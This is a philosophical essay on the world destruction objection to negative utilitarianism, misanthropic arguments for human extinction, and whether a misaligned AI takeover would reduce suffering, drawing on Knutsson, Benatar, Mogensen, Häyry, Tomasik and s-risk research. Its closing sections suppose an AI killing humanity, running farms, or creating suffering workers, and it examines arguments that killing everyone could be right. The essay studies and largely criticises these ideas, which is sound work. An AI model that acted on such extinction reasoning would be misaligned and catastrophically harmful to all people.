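According to Knutsson, Ingemar Hedenius first published the world destruction argument in Swedish in 1955, as an objection to his own view that there are some evils that no goods can counterbalance. According to Petersson's *Ingemar Hedenius moralfilosofi* (2009), Hedenius thought that an act is a duty if and only if it has better effects than anything else the person could do. He also thought that people must reject any moral norm that turns out to have inhuman consequences, so he would have to reject his own theory if it had them. He was not a strict negative utilitarian, since he later listed friendship, love, freedom and beauty among the things that are good in themselves.

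The English version came three years later and was aimed at Karl Popper, who had proposed in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) replacing the greatest happiness of the greatest number with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart imagines a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon is bound to reduce suffering. Negative utilitarianism would therefore make using it the ruler's duty, although people would think it wicked.

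Smart draws the same conclusion about killing one person. The toothache and illness a man would otherwise suffer usually outweigh "the brief misery of the stiletto in his back", so murdering him would benefit him. His family's grief would count against the murder, but they should be glad for him. A state could prevent disorder by issuing licences to kill.

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. According to negative utilitarianism, an act is right if and only if no other available act would leave less suffering.
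2. Someone could be in a position where killing everyone would leave less suffering than anything else she could do.
3. So, according to negative utilitarianism, it would be right for her to kill everyone, and wrong not to.
4. It would not be right for her to kill everyone.

Conclusion: negative utilitarianism is false.

Premise 2 only requires the case to be possible, because a criterion of rightness applies to every possible act. The fact that nobody owns such a weapon is therefore no defence of the theory, though it may be some reassurance about what people who believe the theory could do.

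Popper listed two other principles besides the reduction of suffering: tolerate the tolerant, and resist tyranny. A ruler who blew up the world would presumably be a tyrant. Smart replies that tyranny is bad mostly because it leads to misery in the long run, which it could not do if the world were destroyed. If the principles do conflict, he thinks, anyone who takes negative utilitarianism seriously should let the reduction of suffering override the other two.

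Ord reports that Popper accepted that Smart's conclusion follows if minimising suffering is the criterion of right action, but said he had meant minimising suffering only as a rule of thumb for public policy. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's “Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian”* disputes this reading, because Popper described the three principles as the most important ones in humanitarian ethics. Both sides agree that Popper was not a negative utilitarian.

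Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, repeated the argument in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). He was defending traditional utilitarianism, and most of those who have used the argument since also have some sympathy for that view. Ord gives a harsher version, writing that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world "even by violent means", because the suffering involved would be small compared with that of everyday life. Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist also endorse the argument, although they place themselves in "the negative utilitarian family". This is consistent, because their view resembles the weighted version and the argument is aimed at the strict one.

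### Five cases

Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism has much the same implication. He describes five cases. In two of them, negative utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill everyone:

- Elimination: someone can painlessly kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth.
- Paradise with Suffering: the world has become a paradise, but some suffering would remain in it, possibly mild and brief. Someone can kill everyone there instantly and painlessly.

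In the other three, traditional utilitarianism implies it:

- Traditional Utilitarian Elimination: if life continues, the future will contain more suffering than happiness. Someone can painlessly kill everyone.
- Suboptimal Earth: someone can kill everyone and replace them with new beings, such as genetically modified animals, brains in vats or sentient machines. The future sum of well-being would be greater as a result, possibly only slightly.
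- Suboptimal Paradise: the world has become a paradise without any suffering. Someone can kill everyone there and replace them with beings who have slightly more well-being in total.

The philosopher Dale Jamieson described the replacement problem in 1984, but Knutsson finds that scholars have barely mentioned it since, though they still cite Elimination. J. J. C. Smart thought that a traditional utilitarian would destroy the world only if he believed, like Schopenhauer, that sentient beings are mostly miserable. Suboptimal Paradise is a counterexample, since everybody in it is happy.

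To see how the theories differ, suppose a ruler has three options, and the numbers stand for all future happiness and suffering under each.

| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering | Happiness minus 2.5 × suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity continues | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Everyone dies painlessly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone dies painlessly and AI minds replace them | 200 | 80 | 120 | 0 |

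A traditional utilitarian ranks replacement first, continuing second and the painless end last. A strict negative utilitarian counts only suffering and reverses the order, putting the painless end first and replacement last because it doubles the suffering. The lexical version gives the same ranking as the strict one because no two options involve equal suffering. In the lexical-threshold version, replacement may come first if the suffering is all headaches and disappointments, but the painless end comes first if any of the suffering is bad enough to cross the threshold.

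On the weighted version, the three options tie when suffering counts 2.5 times as much as happiness, and their order reverses above that weight. If suffering counts twice as much, the scores are 20 for continuing, 0 for the end and 40 for replacement. If it counts three times as much, the scores are −20, 0 and −40. Weighted negative utilitarians can therefore avoid the duty to end the world only if they give suffering a low enough weight or the future is happy enough.

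Humanity's survival never ranks first in this example, whatever weight suffering is given, partly because the AI minds have exactly twice as much happiness and suffering as humanity. If their suffering were 100 rather than 80, humanity's survival would rank first for any weight between about 1.7 and 2.5. But no weight gives the people who are already alive a special claim to go on living. On every version, they matter only for the happiness and suffering in their lives, and other beings could supply the happiness.

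### Three defences

Utilitarians have for decades answered smaller cases of this kind, such as the surgeon who kills one patient and uses the organs to save five. Knutsson considers whether any of three of their answers works better for traditional utilitarians than for negative ones.

One answer is that killing everyone would not be so objectionable. A traditional utilitarian might describe an attractive future that would follow. Torbjörn Tännsjö, for example, imagines a night sky in which every point of light is a blissful robot. He favours replacing humanity, though not, as far as Knutsson knows, by killing anyone. A negative utilitarian can instead describe how bad the future might be if humanity survives, since torturers in the late twentieth century could cause more intense pain than their predecessors, and future torturers may do worse.

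Knutsson adds that little of value would be lost, because sentient beings on the whole fare terribly. He cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged laying hens −8 and −7, and beef cattle 6 and 2. For chickens raised for meat, one gave 3 and the other −8, so such estimates are very uncertain. If Knutsson's pessimism is right, it is also a problem for traditional utilitarians, because it makes Traditional Utilitarian Elimination more realistic.

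His best argument for negative utilitarianism here is that the reason for killing matters. People object least to killing when it prevents something worse, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to attack the public. Killing people to make room for happier ones seems much harder to excuse. The difference is real, but the animal benefits from its death and the attacker is a threat, whereas most of the people who would die in Elimination want to live and threaten nobody. In Paradise with Suffering, billions of such people would die to prevent something that might be no worse than a headache.

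Knutsson can answer that the paradise contains nothing good to lose, since he denies that positive well-being exists. He reports that he has never had an experience he would call better than neutral, and that at the high points of his life he mainly felt relief. If he is right, this also answers Ord's complaint that negative utilitarians sacrifice people's happiness, because there is none to sacrifice. Ord says that leaving happiness out of well-being would be "a crazy view about what is good for someone". Knutsson thinks that people who report positive experiences label them differently, without saying they are mistaken, and admits that he is unsure what more he could say to them. His defence therefore depends on the claim that positive well-being does not exist, which most people will reject when they consider their own lives.

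The next answer is that killing everyone would never be the best option in practice. Wild animals would go on suffering if only humans died, and sentient life could evolve again even if all of it died. Killing everyone may also be impossible. Knutsson finds that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, that pathogens would be extremely difficult to use, and that an AI that caused extinction might fill space with new sentient beings. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, notes that a failed attempt would increase suffering, so a utilitarian who knew the odds would not try.

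Another argument against killing everyone comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice. In a very large universe, other agents who reason in similar ways probably face similar decisions. Someone who decides to kill everyone on her planet thereby gains evidence that these agents will also do drastic things, including things she would hate. If there are enough of them, this could make the killing look worse than it would on its own. Traditional and negative utilitarians can make this argument equally well, along with the more ordinary one that they benefit from compromising with people who hold other values.

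Knutsson thinks killing everyone is roughly as likely to be best one day by one standard as by the other, though he does not claim to have settled the matter. An AI might, for example, kill people to use their atoms for something that produced more happiness. But even if killing everyone never turns out to be best, this defence gives a strange reason for leaving people alive, which is that killing them might lead to more suffering later. That reason would disappear if R. N. Smart's ruler had a weapon that also kept life from evolving again.

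The last answer is that good people would not be disposed to kill everyone. Many utilitarians think that people do more good by keeping to firm rules and developing a decent character than by calculating the effects of each act, and someone with such a character would not press the button. Knutsson objects that the act could still be right by the utilitarian standard even if such a person could not bring herself to do it. He adds that it might be best for at least one person, perhaps a president, to be prepared to do it, and that if utilitarians should ever set their rules aside and calculate, they should do so when the stakes are this high. Petersson reports that Hedenius similarly regarded the rule against murder as only approximately right, because in rare cases refraining from murder has worse effects than committing it.

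Knutsson concludes that none of these defences helps traditional utilitarianism more than negative utilitarianism, so the world destruction argument is no reason to prefer the traditional view. This is a good reply to J. J. C. Smart and to Ord, whose sympathies are utilitarian. But it does not show that negative utilitarianism is true, or even that it survives the argument, because anyone who is sure that killing everyone would be wrong in both Elimination and Suboptimal Earth has a reason to reject both theories.

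The comparison is also somewhat uneven. Only negative utilitarianism could require destroying a happy world to prevent a pinprick and putting nothing in its place, while only traditional utilitarianism could require killing everyone to create a world with more suffering than before. Which is worse depends on whether happiness has any value, which the two sides already disagreed about.

### Suffering that no happiness can counterbalance

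A person need not begin as a negative utilitarian to end up near the same view of extinction. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives the lexical-threshold ranking from principles that many people would accept. Two of them concern good and bad lives:

1. Some number of lives of unrelieved agony, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living.
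2. Adding enough lives that are not worth living always makes the world worse, however many excellent lives come with them.

He also assumes that one can always compare two populations, and that if one population is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. He further assumes that people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to which outcome is better.

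If ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of lives that are only slightly bad, then so is a single tortured life. To prove this, suppose that one tortured life were no worse than a million slightly bad ones. Two tortured lives would then be no worse than two million slightly bad ones, and ten billion would be no worse than ten thousand trillion, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any number in place of a million.

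The next step is to add any number of blissful lives, along with enough slightly bad ones to make the world worse than if nobody had been added. Replacing all the slightly bad lives with one tortured life makes the world worse still. So adding one tortured life is worse than adding nobody, no matter how many blissful lives are added with it.

Mogensen does not endorse this conclusion, but he shows that it is hard to avoid. If people unaffected by a choice count in evaluating it, we may have to study the ancient Egyptians before deciding whether to have a child. Giving up the assumption that all populations are comparable is more plausible but achieves little, since ten billion tortured lives would still outweigh any amount of happiness. By one estimate, the expected number of future people is 10<sup>28</sup>, so the expected number of tortured lives would reach ten billion even if only one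 person in a billion billion lived such a life.

Someone who rejects the first principle would most naturally accept that ten billion people in agony would be better than a large enough number of people whose lives are very slightly bad. Someone who rejects the second believes that some lives are so good that they justify any number of slightly bad ones. This could affect how we judge even the present world, which contains about 20 billion chickens and perhaps ten thousand trillion ants. If their lives are slightly bad, an optimist may need to claim that no number of them can outweigh the best human lives.

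Some people find the threshold plausible without any proof. In a story by Ursula K. Le Guin, the happiness of a city called Omelas depends on the misery of one child locked in a cellar, and a few citizens leave when they learn of it. Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with them because the city wrongs the child, not because they believe its happiness is too small to outweigh her suffering. The citizens who leave do nothing to help her. Mogensen no longer shares the reaction when he imagines that the child lives in a far-off country and that the city does not use her but would be destroyed in rescuing her.

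If even one future person will fall below the threshold, the ranking implies that it would be better if no new people came to exist. Mogensen mentions two ways to soften this. The threshold could be so low that nobody can be confident that anyone will ever fall below it. The ranking is also only an axiology, so unlike strict negative utilitarianism, it implies no duty to kill unless we also assume that people must always bring about the best outcome.

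### Häyry's second need

Häyry tries to remove the duty to destroy the world while remaining a negative utilitarian. He gives happiness no weight, but where the strict theory counts only suffering, he counts the frustration of two fundamental needs, the need not to suffer and the need to run one's own life. He holds that frustrating either is equally bad. If reducing the frustration of some people's needs would frustrate other people's needs more, his theory doesn't settle the case, and people have to decide it by a fuller ethical inquiry.

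If all of humanity freely agreed to die out, Häyry would consider this prudent, since it would end suffering. He would not consider it a duty, because people who can help themselves and choose not to are wronging nobody. He also holds that one person may not make humanity vanish by pressing a button. In his view, humanity can collectively accept the suffering that comes with its survival, and the person with the button has no say in this. He thinks those who disagree may end their own lives but not other people's. He extends some of this protection to animals, which mostly try to stay alive even though they cannot deliberate about it.

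The second need could not block the killing on its own. Häyry says that the longer humanity lasts, the more pain and thwarted autonomy there will be. If the aim were to minimise the total of both, killing everyone would still achieve it, because it would override eight billion wills once and prevent all later frustration. The rule against trading one person's needs for another's blocks the killing. Häyry calls this rule a side constraint and acknowledges that it takes his theory beyond standard utilitarianism. He also says that he adjusted the theory until it fitted his intuitions, which is a common method in ethics but in effect concedes R. N. Smart's point about the original version.

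The claim that humanity consents to its suffering is harder to accept. Humanity has never made that decision together, and the fact that most other people want the species to survive does not mean that a person in agony accepts her pain. Future children cannot consent in advance, which is why Häyry thinks there is a strong, though not conclusive, case against having them. Pressing the button is still easier to rule out than he suggests, because it would kill people who have plainly not agreed to die. One can object to that without supposing that the species has a will of its own.

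### Rights and side constraints

A side constraint limits what a person may do to bring about a better outcome. If people have a right not to be killed, others may not kill them, even to prevent a larger amount of suffering. In the numerical example, this rules out both the painless end and the replacement, whatever their scores, so humanity continues with its 40 units of suffering. Suppose the ruler could also offer people the means to stop having children, which they were free to refuse, and that this led to 10 units of suffering. This option would violate nobody's rights, so someone who accepted the constraint but otherwise cared only about suffering would choose it.

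The constraint against killing has to be independent of the aim of reducing suffering. If killing is wrong only because it usually leads to misery, R. N. Smart's reply to Popper applies, and the objection to killing no longer holds if nobody is left to suffer. A strict negative utilitarian who adds an independent right to life therefore gives up the strict theory, though she keeps its ranking of outcomes. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that many philosophers combine a similar priority for reducing suffering with other values that forbid destroying the world.

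J. J. C. Smart argued that any moral system based on duties rather than consequences must, in some possible cases, require people to allow misery they could have prevented. If humanity's future held centuries of torture, a constraint against killing would forbid killing everyone even if nothing else could prevent the torture. Those who accept the constraint usually find this more plausible than permitting the killing, especially since nobody can be certain what the future holds.

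A constraint against killing forbids building or releasing an AI in order to end humanity. Any duty to try to stop a misaligned AI that someone else has built depends on whether the right to life includes a claim to protection. In Häyry's theory it does, so people have at least a provisional duty to help others who face an untimely death that they do not accept and cannot avert by themselves.

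## Misanthropy: human cruelty as a reason for human extinction

Antinatalists and negative utilitarians who favour extinction are mostly concerned with the suffering in lives, whatever its cause, while misanthropes are concerned with the harm that people, even happy ones, do to chickens, forests and each other.

### Judging humanity without hating it

Dictionaries define misanthropy as hatred of mankind, and philosophers have tended to condemn it for requiring hatred and condoning violence. Kidd (2021), in *Varieties of Philosophical Misanthropy*, rejects the dictionary definition and describes misanthropy as "systematic condemnation of the moral character of humankind as it has come to be". A person can make that judgment sorrowfully or calmly, and a Buddhist misanthrope has religious reasons not to hate anyone.

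Kidd builds on David Cooper's *Animals and Misanthropy* (2018), which condemns humanity largely for how it treats animals. Cooper thinks a misanthrope must do more than list human vices, because a critic could blame them all on psychopaths or on unusual conditions such as civil war. The misanthrope must also show that the vices are ubiquitous, affecting almost every part of human life, and entrenched, so that a little moral effort would not remove them. Factory farming seems to meet both conditions, since ordinary people support it whenever they buy cheap eggs, and whole industries depend on it.

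Toby Svoboda defines a misanthrope more simply, as someone who believes that human beings are bad and views them accordingly, but who need not dislike or despise them. In Cooper's account, misanthropy is a verdict on humanity as a whole, so a misanthrope can still admire individuals. Jonathan Swift said that he detested "that animal called man" but heartily loved John, Peter and Thomas. A misanthrope also need not believe that human nature is bad. Kidd argues that people may be decent by nature and still live in ways that corrupt them.

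Kidd describes four ways of living with such a verdict, and takes the names of the first two from Kant. An Enemy of Mankind wants to harm people, or at least to see them harmed. A Fugitive withdraws from them. An Activist, such as Confucius in his earlier career, tries to reform them. A Quietist lives modestly among them, avoids their worst habits and does what good she can close to home. Cooper is a Quietist because he thinks people are unlikely to improve much and no single person could do much to change that. Many misanthropes never settle on one of these ways and waver painfully between them.

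Enemies sometimes only wait and hope instead of acting. Kidd gives the example of users of a misanthropy forum on Reddit who ask, "Where is a giant meteor when you need one?" A misanthrope who hopes for an AI takeover has much the same attitude.

### Benatar's misanthropic argument

Benatar (2015), in *The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-natalism*, argues against having children without relying on his asymmetry between pain and pleasure. The argument has two premises:

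1. If a species does enormous harm and will probably go on doing it, people have a presumptive duty not to create new members of that species.
2. Humans are such a species, because they hurt and kill other beings on an enormous scale.

Conclusion: people have a presumptive duty not to create new humans.

A presumptive duty holds unless there is a good enough reason to do otherwise. To support the first premise, Benatar asks readers to imagine that people bred an animal as destructive as humans. People would widely condemn the breeders, even if some of the animals turned out to be harmless, because each new one would be likely to do serious damage.

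To support the second premise, he lists the genocides of the twentieth century and much older slaughters, including those of Genghis Khan, whom he holds responsible for killing 11.1 per cent of the world's population. He adds everyday assault, betrayal and lying, and people's tendency to obey authority even when it leads them to hurt others. He also counts pollution and the destruction of forests, which harm both people and animals. But the vast majority of the victims are animals that people kill for food.

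According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Benatar thinks prospective parents can rarely justify having a child by arguing that the child will do more good than harm. The good would have to make up for the harm to animals as well as to people, and he doubts that saving even two lives makes up for one murder. He also excludes benefits to future generations, since those generations would not exist if people fulfilled the duty not to have children. He allows that an exceptional child might do enough good, but doubts that parents could know this beforehand.

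The misanthropic argument depends on how people currently live. Benatar estimates that the average meat eater consumes at least 1,690 animals in a lifetime, which is probably most of the killing an ordinary person is involved in. A couple who could be sure of raising a lifelong vegan would therefore have a much weaker duty not to have a child. If a whole society gave up farming animals, the duty would weaken for everyone in it. The asymmetry argument, by contrast, would apply even if everyone were morally perfect.

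The argument also concerns only births. The first premise requires people not to create dangerous beings themselves, but it does not require them to kill existing ones or even to stop other people from breeding more. Sauchelli (2025), in *Axiological pessimism, procreation and collective responsibility*, reaches a similar conclusion about humanity as a whole, though his concern is an evil that human existence causes for humans. He argues that people have a collective duty to end procreation, provided that ending it does not generate more of the same evil. A massacre would probably not meet that condition.

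Benatar's comparison could also be used to justify killing people. If people had bred an animal that killed billions of other creatures a year, a government would probably cull the animals as well as stop the breeders. A misanthrope who opposes culling humans needs a reason why killing people is different, and the misanthropic argument does not provide one.

### The animals people kill for food

80,000 Hours' *Factory farming* estimates that people slaughter 72 to 77 billion chickens a year, about nine for every person alive, along with 1.5 billion pigs and 300 million cattle. The chickens include 3 to 9 billion male chicks, which the egg industry kills because they will never lay eggs. Benatar's older figures also include about 104 billion aquatic animals, and another 5 billion that fishing crews catch by accident.

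The number of deaths does not measure how well the animals live. Knutsson's defence of negative utilitarianism uses ratings by two experts, the agricultural economist Bailey Norwood and the animal welfare specialist Sara Shields. They rated the lives of animals on conventional American farms on a scale from −10 (worst) to 10 (best).

| Animal | Norwood | Shields |
|---|---|---|
| Laying hens in cages | −8 | −7 |
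| Pigs raised for meat | −2 | −5 |
| Chickens raised for meat | 3 | −8 |
| Beef cattle | 6 | 2 |

These scores are the judgements of two people. In emails that Knutsson (2013) published, Norwood called his "little more than judgment calls". He mainly considered what an animal feels over its whole life, so slaughter, which is over quickly, hardly affected his scores, while lasting hardship counted for much more. He gave breeding pigs −7, partly because of the crates that confine them, and the parents of meat chickens −4, because farmers keep them close to starvation. He also marked eggs down for the killing of male chicks, and said he would do so even if the chicks felt no pain, although he could not explain exactly why.

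The disagreement about meat chickens matters most, since they account for about 69 billion of the deaths. Mogensen reports that Norwood and his co-author Jayson Lusk point out that these birds have plenty of food and water, and that only about 5 per cent die before slaughter. He also quotes a writer who describes birds so top-heavy that they spend most of the day lying down, often in dirty litter, and develop blisters and sores. Faunalytics' *Rating Animals’ Quality Of Life* describes a study that gave no farmed animal a positive rating and put factory-farmed chickens and turkeys at the bottom. According to *Farmed animals may have positive lives now or in a few decades?*, a post about such estimates, fairly small changes in the weight given to different pains could turn the result from negative to positive. Caged hens are the clearest case for the misanthrope, because both experts put them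 near the bottom of the scale.

Some people have tried to set this suffering against human happiness. Kyle Fish made a rough estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum by multiplying the population of each species by two numbers. One is how wide a range of good and bad experience an animal is capable of, compared with a human. The other is how well its life goes, from −1 to 1. For people in 2021 he used 1 and 0.6, and for chickens 0.332 and −0.5. With 8 billion people and the 24 billion chickens that are alive on farms at any one time, the totals in billions are:

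- People: 8 × 1 × 0.6 = 4.8
- Chickens: 24 × 0.332 × (−0.5) ≈ −4.0

In Fish's estimate, the suffering of chickens alone nearly cancels out human happiness, and the huge number of farmed fish and shrimp brings the total below zero. But the result depends heavily on his assumptions. If a chicken's range of experience were a tenth of what he assumed, the figure for chickens would shrink to −0.4. The estimate also leaves out wild animals, which could raise or lower the total.

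When a commenter took the estimate to imply that human extinction would be very good, Fish called this a "grave misconstrual". He said that his findings were highly uncertain, and that even if they weren't, there could be many reasons to think extinction would be bad.

An optimist who thinks that no number of slightly bad lives can outweigh the best human lives would reject adding the lives together at all. Mogensen suggests that a meat chicken's life may be only slightly bad, but this would be much harder to say of a hen whose life both experts rate as close to the worst possible.

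### Environmental misanthropes and Todd May

Other misanthropes are more concerned with wild nature. Mogensen cites studies which found that land vertebrate numbers had fallen by 28 per cent on average over about forty years, and marine vertebrate numbers by 22 per cent. Environmentalists who conclude that the rest of life would be better off without people disagree completely about what to do.

The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose motto is "May we live long and die out", rejects killing because it holds that extinction should be each person's free choice. Kidd (2020) still places the movement at the extreme end of misanthropy in *Philosophical Misanthropy*, and he notes elsewhere that some of its members welcome the prospect of humanity's destruction. The Gaia Liberation Front calls humanity a cancer on the biosphere and wants it exterminated. Both groups accept the value premise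 that a world without humans would be better, so the premise alone does not imply whether people should stop having children or commit mass murder.

The best-known recent argument for human extinction based on animal suffering is in a 2018 *New York Times* essay by the philosopher Todd May. He tentatively concluded that extinction would be a tragedy, because reason, art and science would disappear with the species, but that it might also be a good thing. His reason was that there is "just too much torment wreaked upon too many animals", which he thought was almost certain to continue and likely to increase.

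May said he had no final answer to whether people alive today should die, but that demanding their deaths would cause great suffering to people with much to lose, whereas people who never exist lose nothing. His view is therefore close to Benatar's in practice, and it gives little support to anyone who hopes that an AI will kill everyone.

### From guilt to extinction

Killing all humans would be a very strange punishment for cruelty. It would kill about two billion children under fifteen, including babies who have never harmed anything. It would also kill surviving victims of the atrocities on Benatar's list, such as Tutsis who lived through the genocide in Rwanda. Cooper can condemn humanity collectively without condemning each of these people, but a punishment that kills all humans would fall on every one of them.

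Adults who share the blame do not obviously deserve to die either. Hundreds of millions of people contribute to cruelty by buying eggs from caged hens, but even those who think this is very wrong would hardly say that the buyers deserve death.

A misanthrope can appeal to the defence of others instead of punishment. People may kill an attacker when there is no other way to save the victim, whether or not the attacker deserves to die. If an ordinary person will be responsible for the deaths of more than a thousand animals, perhaps killing her is a way of defending them. This is a better argument than the one from guilt, and it would explain why a government might cull Benatar's imaginary animals.

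Defensive killing is usually thought permissible only if it is necessary, proportionate and aimed at those who pose the threat. Killing all of humanity would not meet the last condition, since many of the dead would be small children or vegans. Whether it would be proportionate depends on how much a chicken's life counts compared with a human's, and a misanthrope may disagree with nearly everyone else about that. It would be necessary only if nothing else could stop people from harming animals.

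Some evidence suggests that they could. Norwood gave caged hens −8 and cage-free hens 2, even after lowering the cage-free score for a higher death rate. He gave pigs on conventional farms −2 and pigs with shelter and pasture 4. If he is even roughly right, different housing can turn a bad life into a fairly good one without a great change in human character. This also fits how many misanthropes explain human failings. Daily Philosophy's *Transhumanism and Misanthropy* attributes the greed and waste that environmental misanthropes decry to social and economic systems more than to the vices of individual people. People can change such systems, though it may take a long time.

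Cooper would answer that they probably won't, at least not dramatically. He may be right, but his pessimism leads him to relieve the suffering of particular creatures, not to wish for human extinction. The argument that extinction would protect animals requires the much bolder prediction that cruelty on something like today's scale will last as long as humanity does.

Misanthropes who welcome a misaligned AI also face a consistency problem. An AI that killed everyone because people were in its way, or because it had a use for their atoms, would treat humans much as humans treat chickens. Anyone who condemns people for killing billions of sentient beings for their own purposes should object when a machine does the same. A misanthrope could reply that she doesn't care who is guilty, only whether animals would be better off. Her case would then depend on what happened to animals after humans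 were gone.

### What would happen to the animals

Most farmed chickens and pigs live indoors and rely on people or machines for food, water and ventilation. If humans suddenly disappeared and nothing kept the equipment running, most animals in closed sheds would die of thirst, hunger or heat. These would be terrible deaths, probably worse than slaughter for many of the animals. Some cattle and sheep on pasture would survive. But farmers kill as many chickens every four months as are alive at any one time, so after about four months, continued farming would have killed more chickens than humanity's disappearance did. If farming stopped for good, and if the lives of farmed animals are as bad as Shields thinks, their suffering would fall enormously.

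However, an AI takeover is far from guaranteed to end farming. Suppose a company had trained the AI to run its egg business, and the AI's goal was to produce as many eggs as possible. It would have reason to keep the hens alive after humans died out and to build more cages, with no inspectors or protesters to stop it. Other AIs might use animals for experiments or as a source of biological materials. An end to farming may still be more likely than these outcomes, since an AI doesn't eat meat.

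Wild animals would probably become more numerous after human extinction if an AI left the land alone, since farms and cities would turn into forest and grassland. Mogensen shows that this is a problem for May, who objects both to factory farming and to the loss of wild animals. The decline in wild animal numbers reduces welfare only if the animals' lives are worth living. If their lives are mostly bad, as many people concerned with suffering believe, human expansion has prevented a great deal of misery, and human extinction would allow more of it.

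Nobody knows which of these is true. The environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott conjectured in 1980 that farmed and laboratory animals suffer no more than wild animals suffer from predators, disease, hunger and cold. The ratings that Faunalytics describes put wild chimpanzees close to the top of the scale and wild insects and fish, which vastly outnumber chimpanzees, near the bottom. Mogensen considers the arguments for pessimism about wild animals far from conclusive.

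An environmentalist who values species and ecosystems for their own sake can ignore this question, but she still has to assume that the AI would leave them alone. An AI that sought as much energy and material as it could get might cover the land with solar panels and data centres, strip the sea floor for minerals and let the climate change in whatever way suited its machines. Wild nature might not survive an economy that, unlike the human one it has survived, doesn't need farmland, clean water or breathable air.

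Human extinction would also remove the only beings known to help other species on any significant scale. People run sanctuaries, pass laws against cruelty and refuse to eat meat, and a few study how to reduce the suffering of wild animals. Mogensen adds that in roughly a billion years the brightening sun may destroy the biosphere unless human technology protects it. An AI could in principle take over all this work, and it might include minds whose own suffering would matter. But a misaligned AI would help animals only if its goal happened to require it.

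The counter-argument is that humans harm far more animals than they will ever help, and the record so far supports it. In 1961, by Fish's count, farmed chickens outnumbered people by less than a billion, and now there are about three chickens for every person. No sanctuary or welfare law has made up for that increase, and very few animals have benefited from human compassion.

But the claim that humans will never help more than they harm is a forecast about the whole human future, and sixty years of growth in poultry farming is weak evidence for it. People could also close the farms and survive. That would do as much for farmed animals as human extinction could, without the risk that an AI would take over the farms. A misanthrope who thinks people will never agree to this has to believe that an AI with unknown goals would treat animals better than people do.

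## Whether a misaligned AI takeover would reduce suffering

An AI that took over the world could create new minds as well as change the lives of existing animals. Tomasik, whose main concern is to reduce suffering, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* that the popular picture of a takeover leaves out the digital life that the AI would create. In that picture, a rogue AI kills all biological life on Earth, mines other planets for resources, and so ends suffering wherever it goes. If Tomasik is right about digital life, people who want an empty world have more reason to fear an AI takeover than most other causes of human extinction.

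### Extinction by AI and by other causes

A pathogen or a nuclear war that killed every human would also end human technology, and other planets would stay as they are unless another intelligent species evolved here or came from elsewhere. An AI that killed every human in pursuit of some goal would still have that goal, along with its computers and factories. Knutsson calls this a crucial difference, because the AI might expand beyond Earth for more resources and create vastly more sentient beings than it had killed. He takes this to suggest that killing everyone with an AI would never be the best choice for a negative utilitarian. He allows that somebody might one day be confident enough of an AI's values to think otherwise, but nobody could have that confidence in a misaligned AI, whose goals are by definition unintended.

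Lukas Gloor makes a similar comparison in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, an essay for people who care most about preventing bad outcomes. He writes that biological and nuclear catastrophes set technology back, while superintelligent AI "drives it all the way up". He estimates that a large biological or nuclear catastrophe is about 80 to 93 per cent likely only to delay the settlement of space, because some people would probably survive and their descendants could rebuild. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few thousand would hardly affect how many minds eventually existed. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, wrote earlier in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) that outcomes in which humans go extinct "could differ tremendously" in how much suffering they contain.

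The comparison assumes that the AI keeps running and growing. If it shut down along with the power stations, it would leave much the same world as a pandemic would. An AI that lasted would probably expand, but the extent could vary greatly. Tomasik would much prefer an uncontrolled AI that minimised something, such as cancer, to one that maximised something, such as paperclips, though he guesses that minimisers are less common.

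### Suffering on an astronomical scale

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of an outcome in which the amount of severe suffering far exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. The definition ignores how much happiness comes with the suffering. A future in which 99 per cent of an enormous population were happy could still meet it if the other 1 per cent were in misery. A traditional utilitarian might welcome such a future, but a strict negative utilitarian would think it far worse than the present.

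Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10<sup>25</sup> minds. If an AI used one star this way and only one mind in a billion suffered, there would be 10<sup>16</sup> suffering minds, more than a million times the number of people alive today.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* sorts s-risks by their causes. Incidental s-risks are side effects of large projects, agential ones come from deliberate harm, and natural ones come from processes that nobody starts or stops. The guide's nearest historical precedent is factory farming, which resembles an incidental s-risk because the suffering is a side effect of producing cheap meat. An AI indifferent to suffering could cause it in the same way on a larger scale, and for a very long time if nobody could change the AI's goals.

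### Workers that can suffer

A superintelligence would need a lot of work done, and it might create robots or software agents to do it. Sotala and Gloor call the parts of such a system that can suffer "suffering subroutines". They argue that pain guides animals' behaviour, for instance by making them rest an injured leg, and that because evolution arrived at pain, it may be the simplest way to do this. An AI might give its workers something like pain for the same reason. People often relieve each other's pain out of empathy, but empathy evolved for reasons, such as raising children, that would not apply to an AI in sole control of the world. An indifferent AI would not relieve its workers' pain if doing so took any resources.

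The workers might also have little happiness to offset their pain. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's hypothesis that negative emotions prompt specific responses, as fear prompts flight, while positive ones encourage open-ended activities, such as play, that build skills and friendships. An AI that met all its workers' needs and wanted them to stay obedient might find their fear useful but not their joy.

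Tomasik finds it plausible that a robot sent to build a factory in unfamiliar terrain would feel something like stress or fear, provided it avoided danger by methods similar to an animal's. Its designer might switch off physical pain so that it would sacrifice itself when necessary, but Tomasik suspects that a sufficiently intelligent robot could still be distressed at failing its task.

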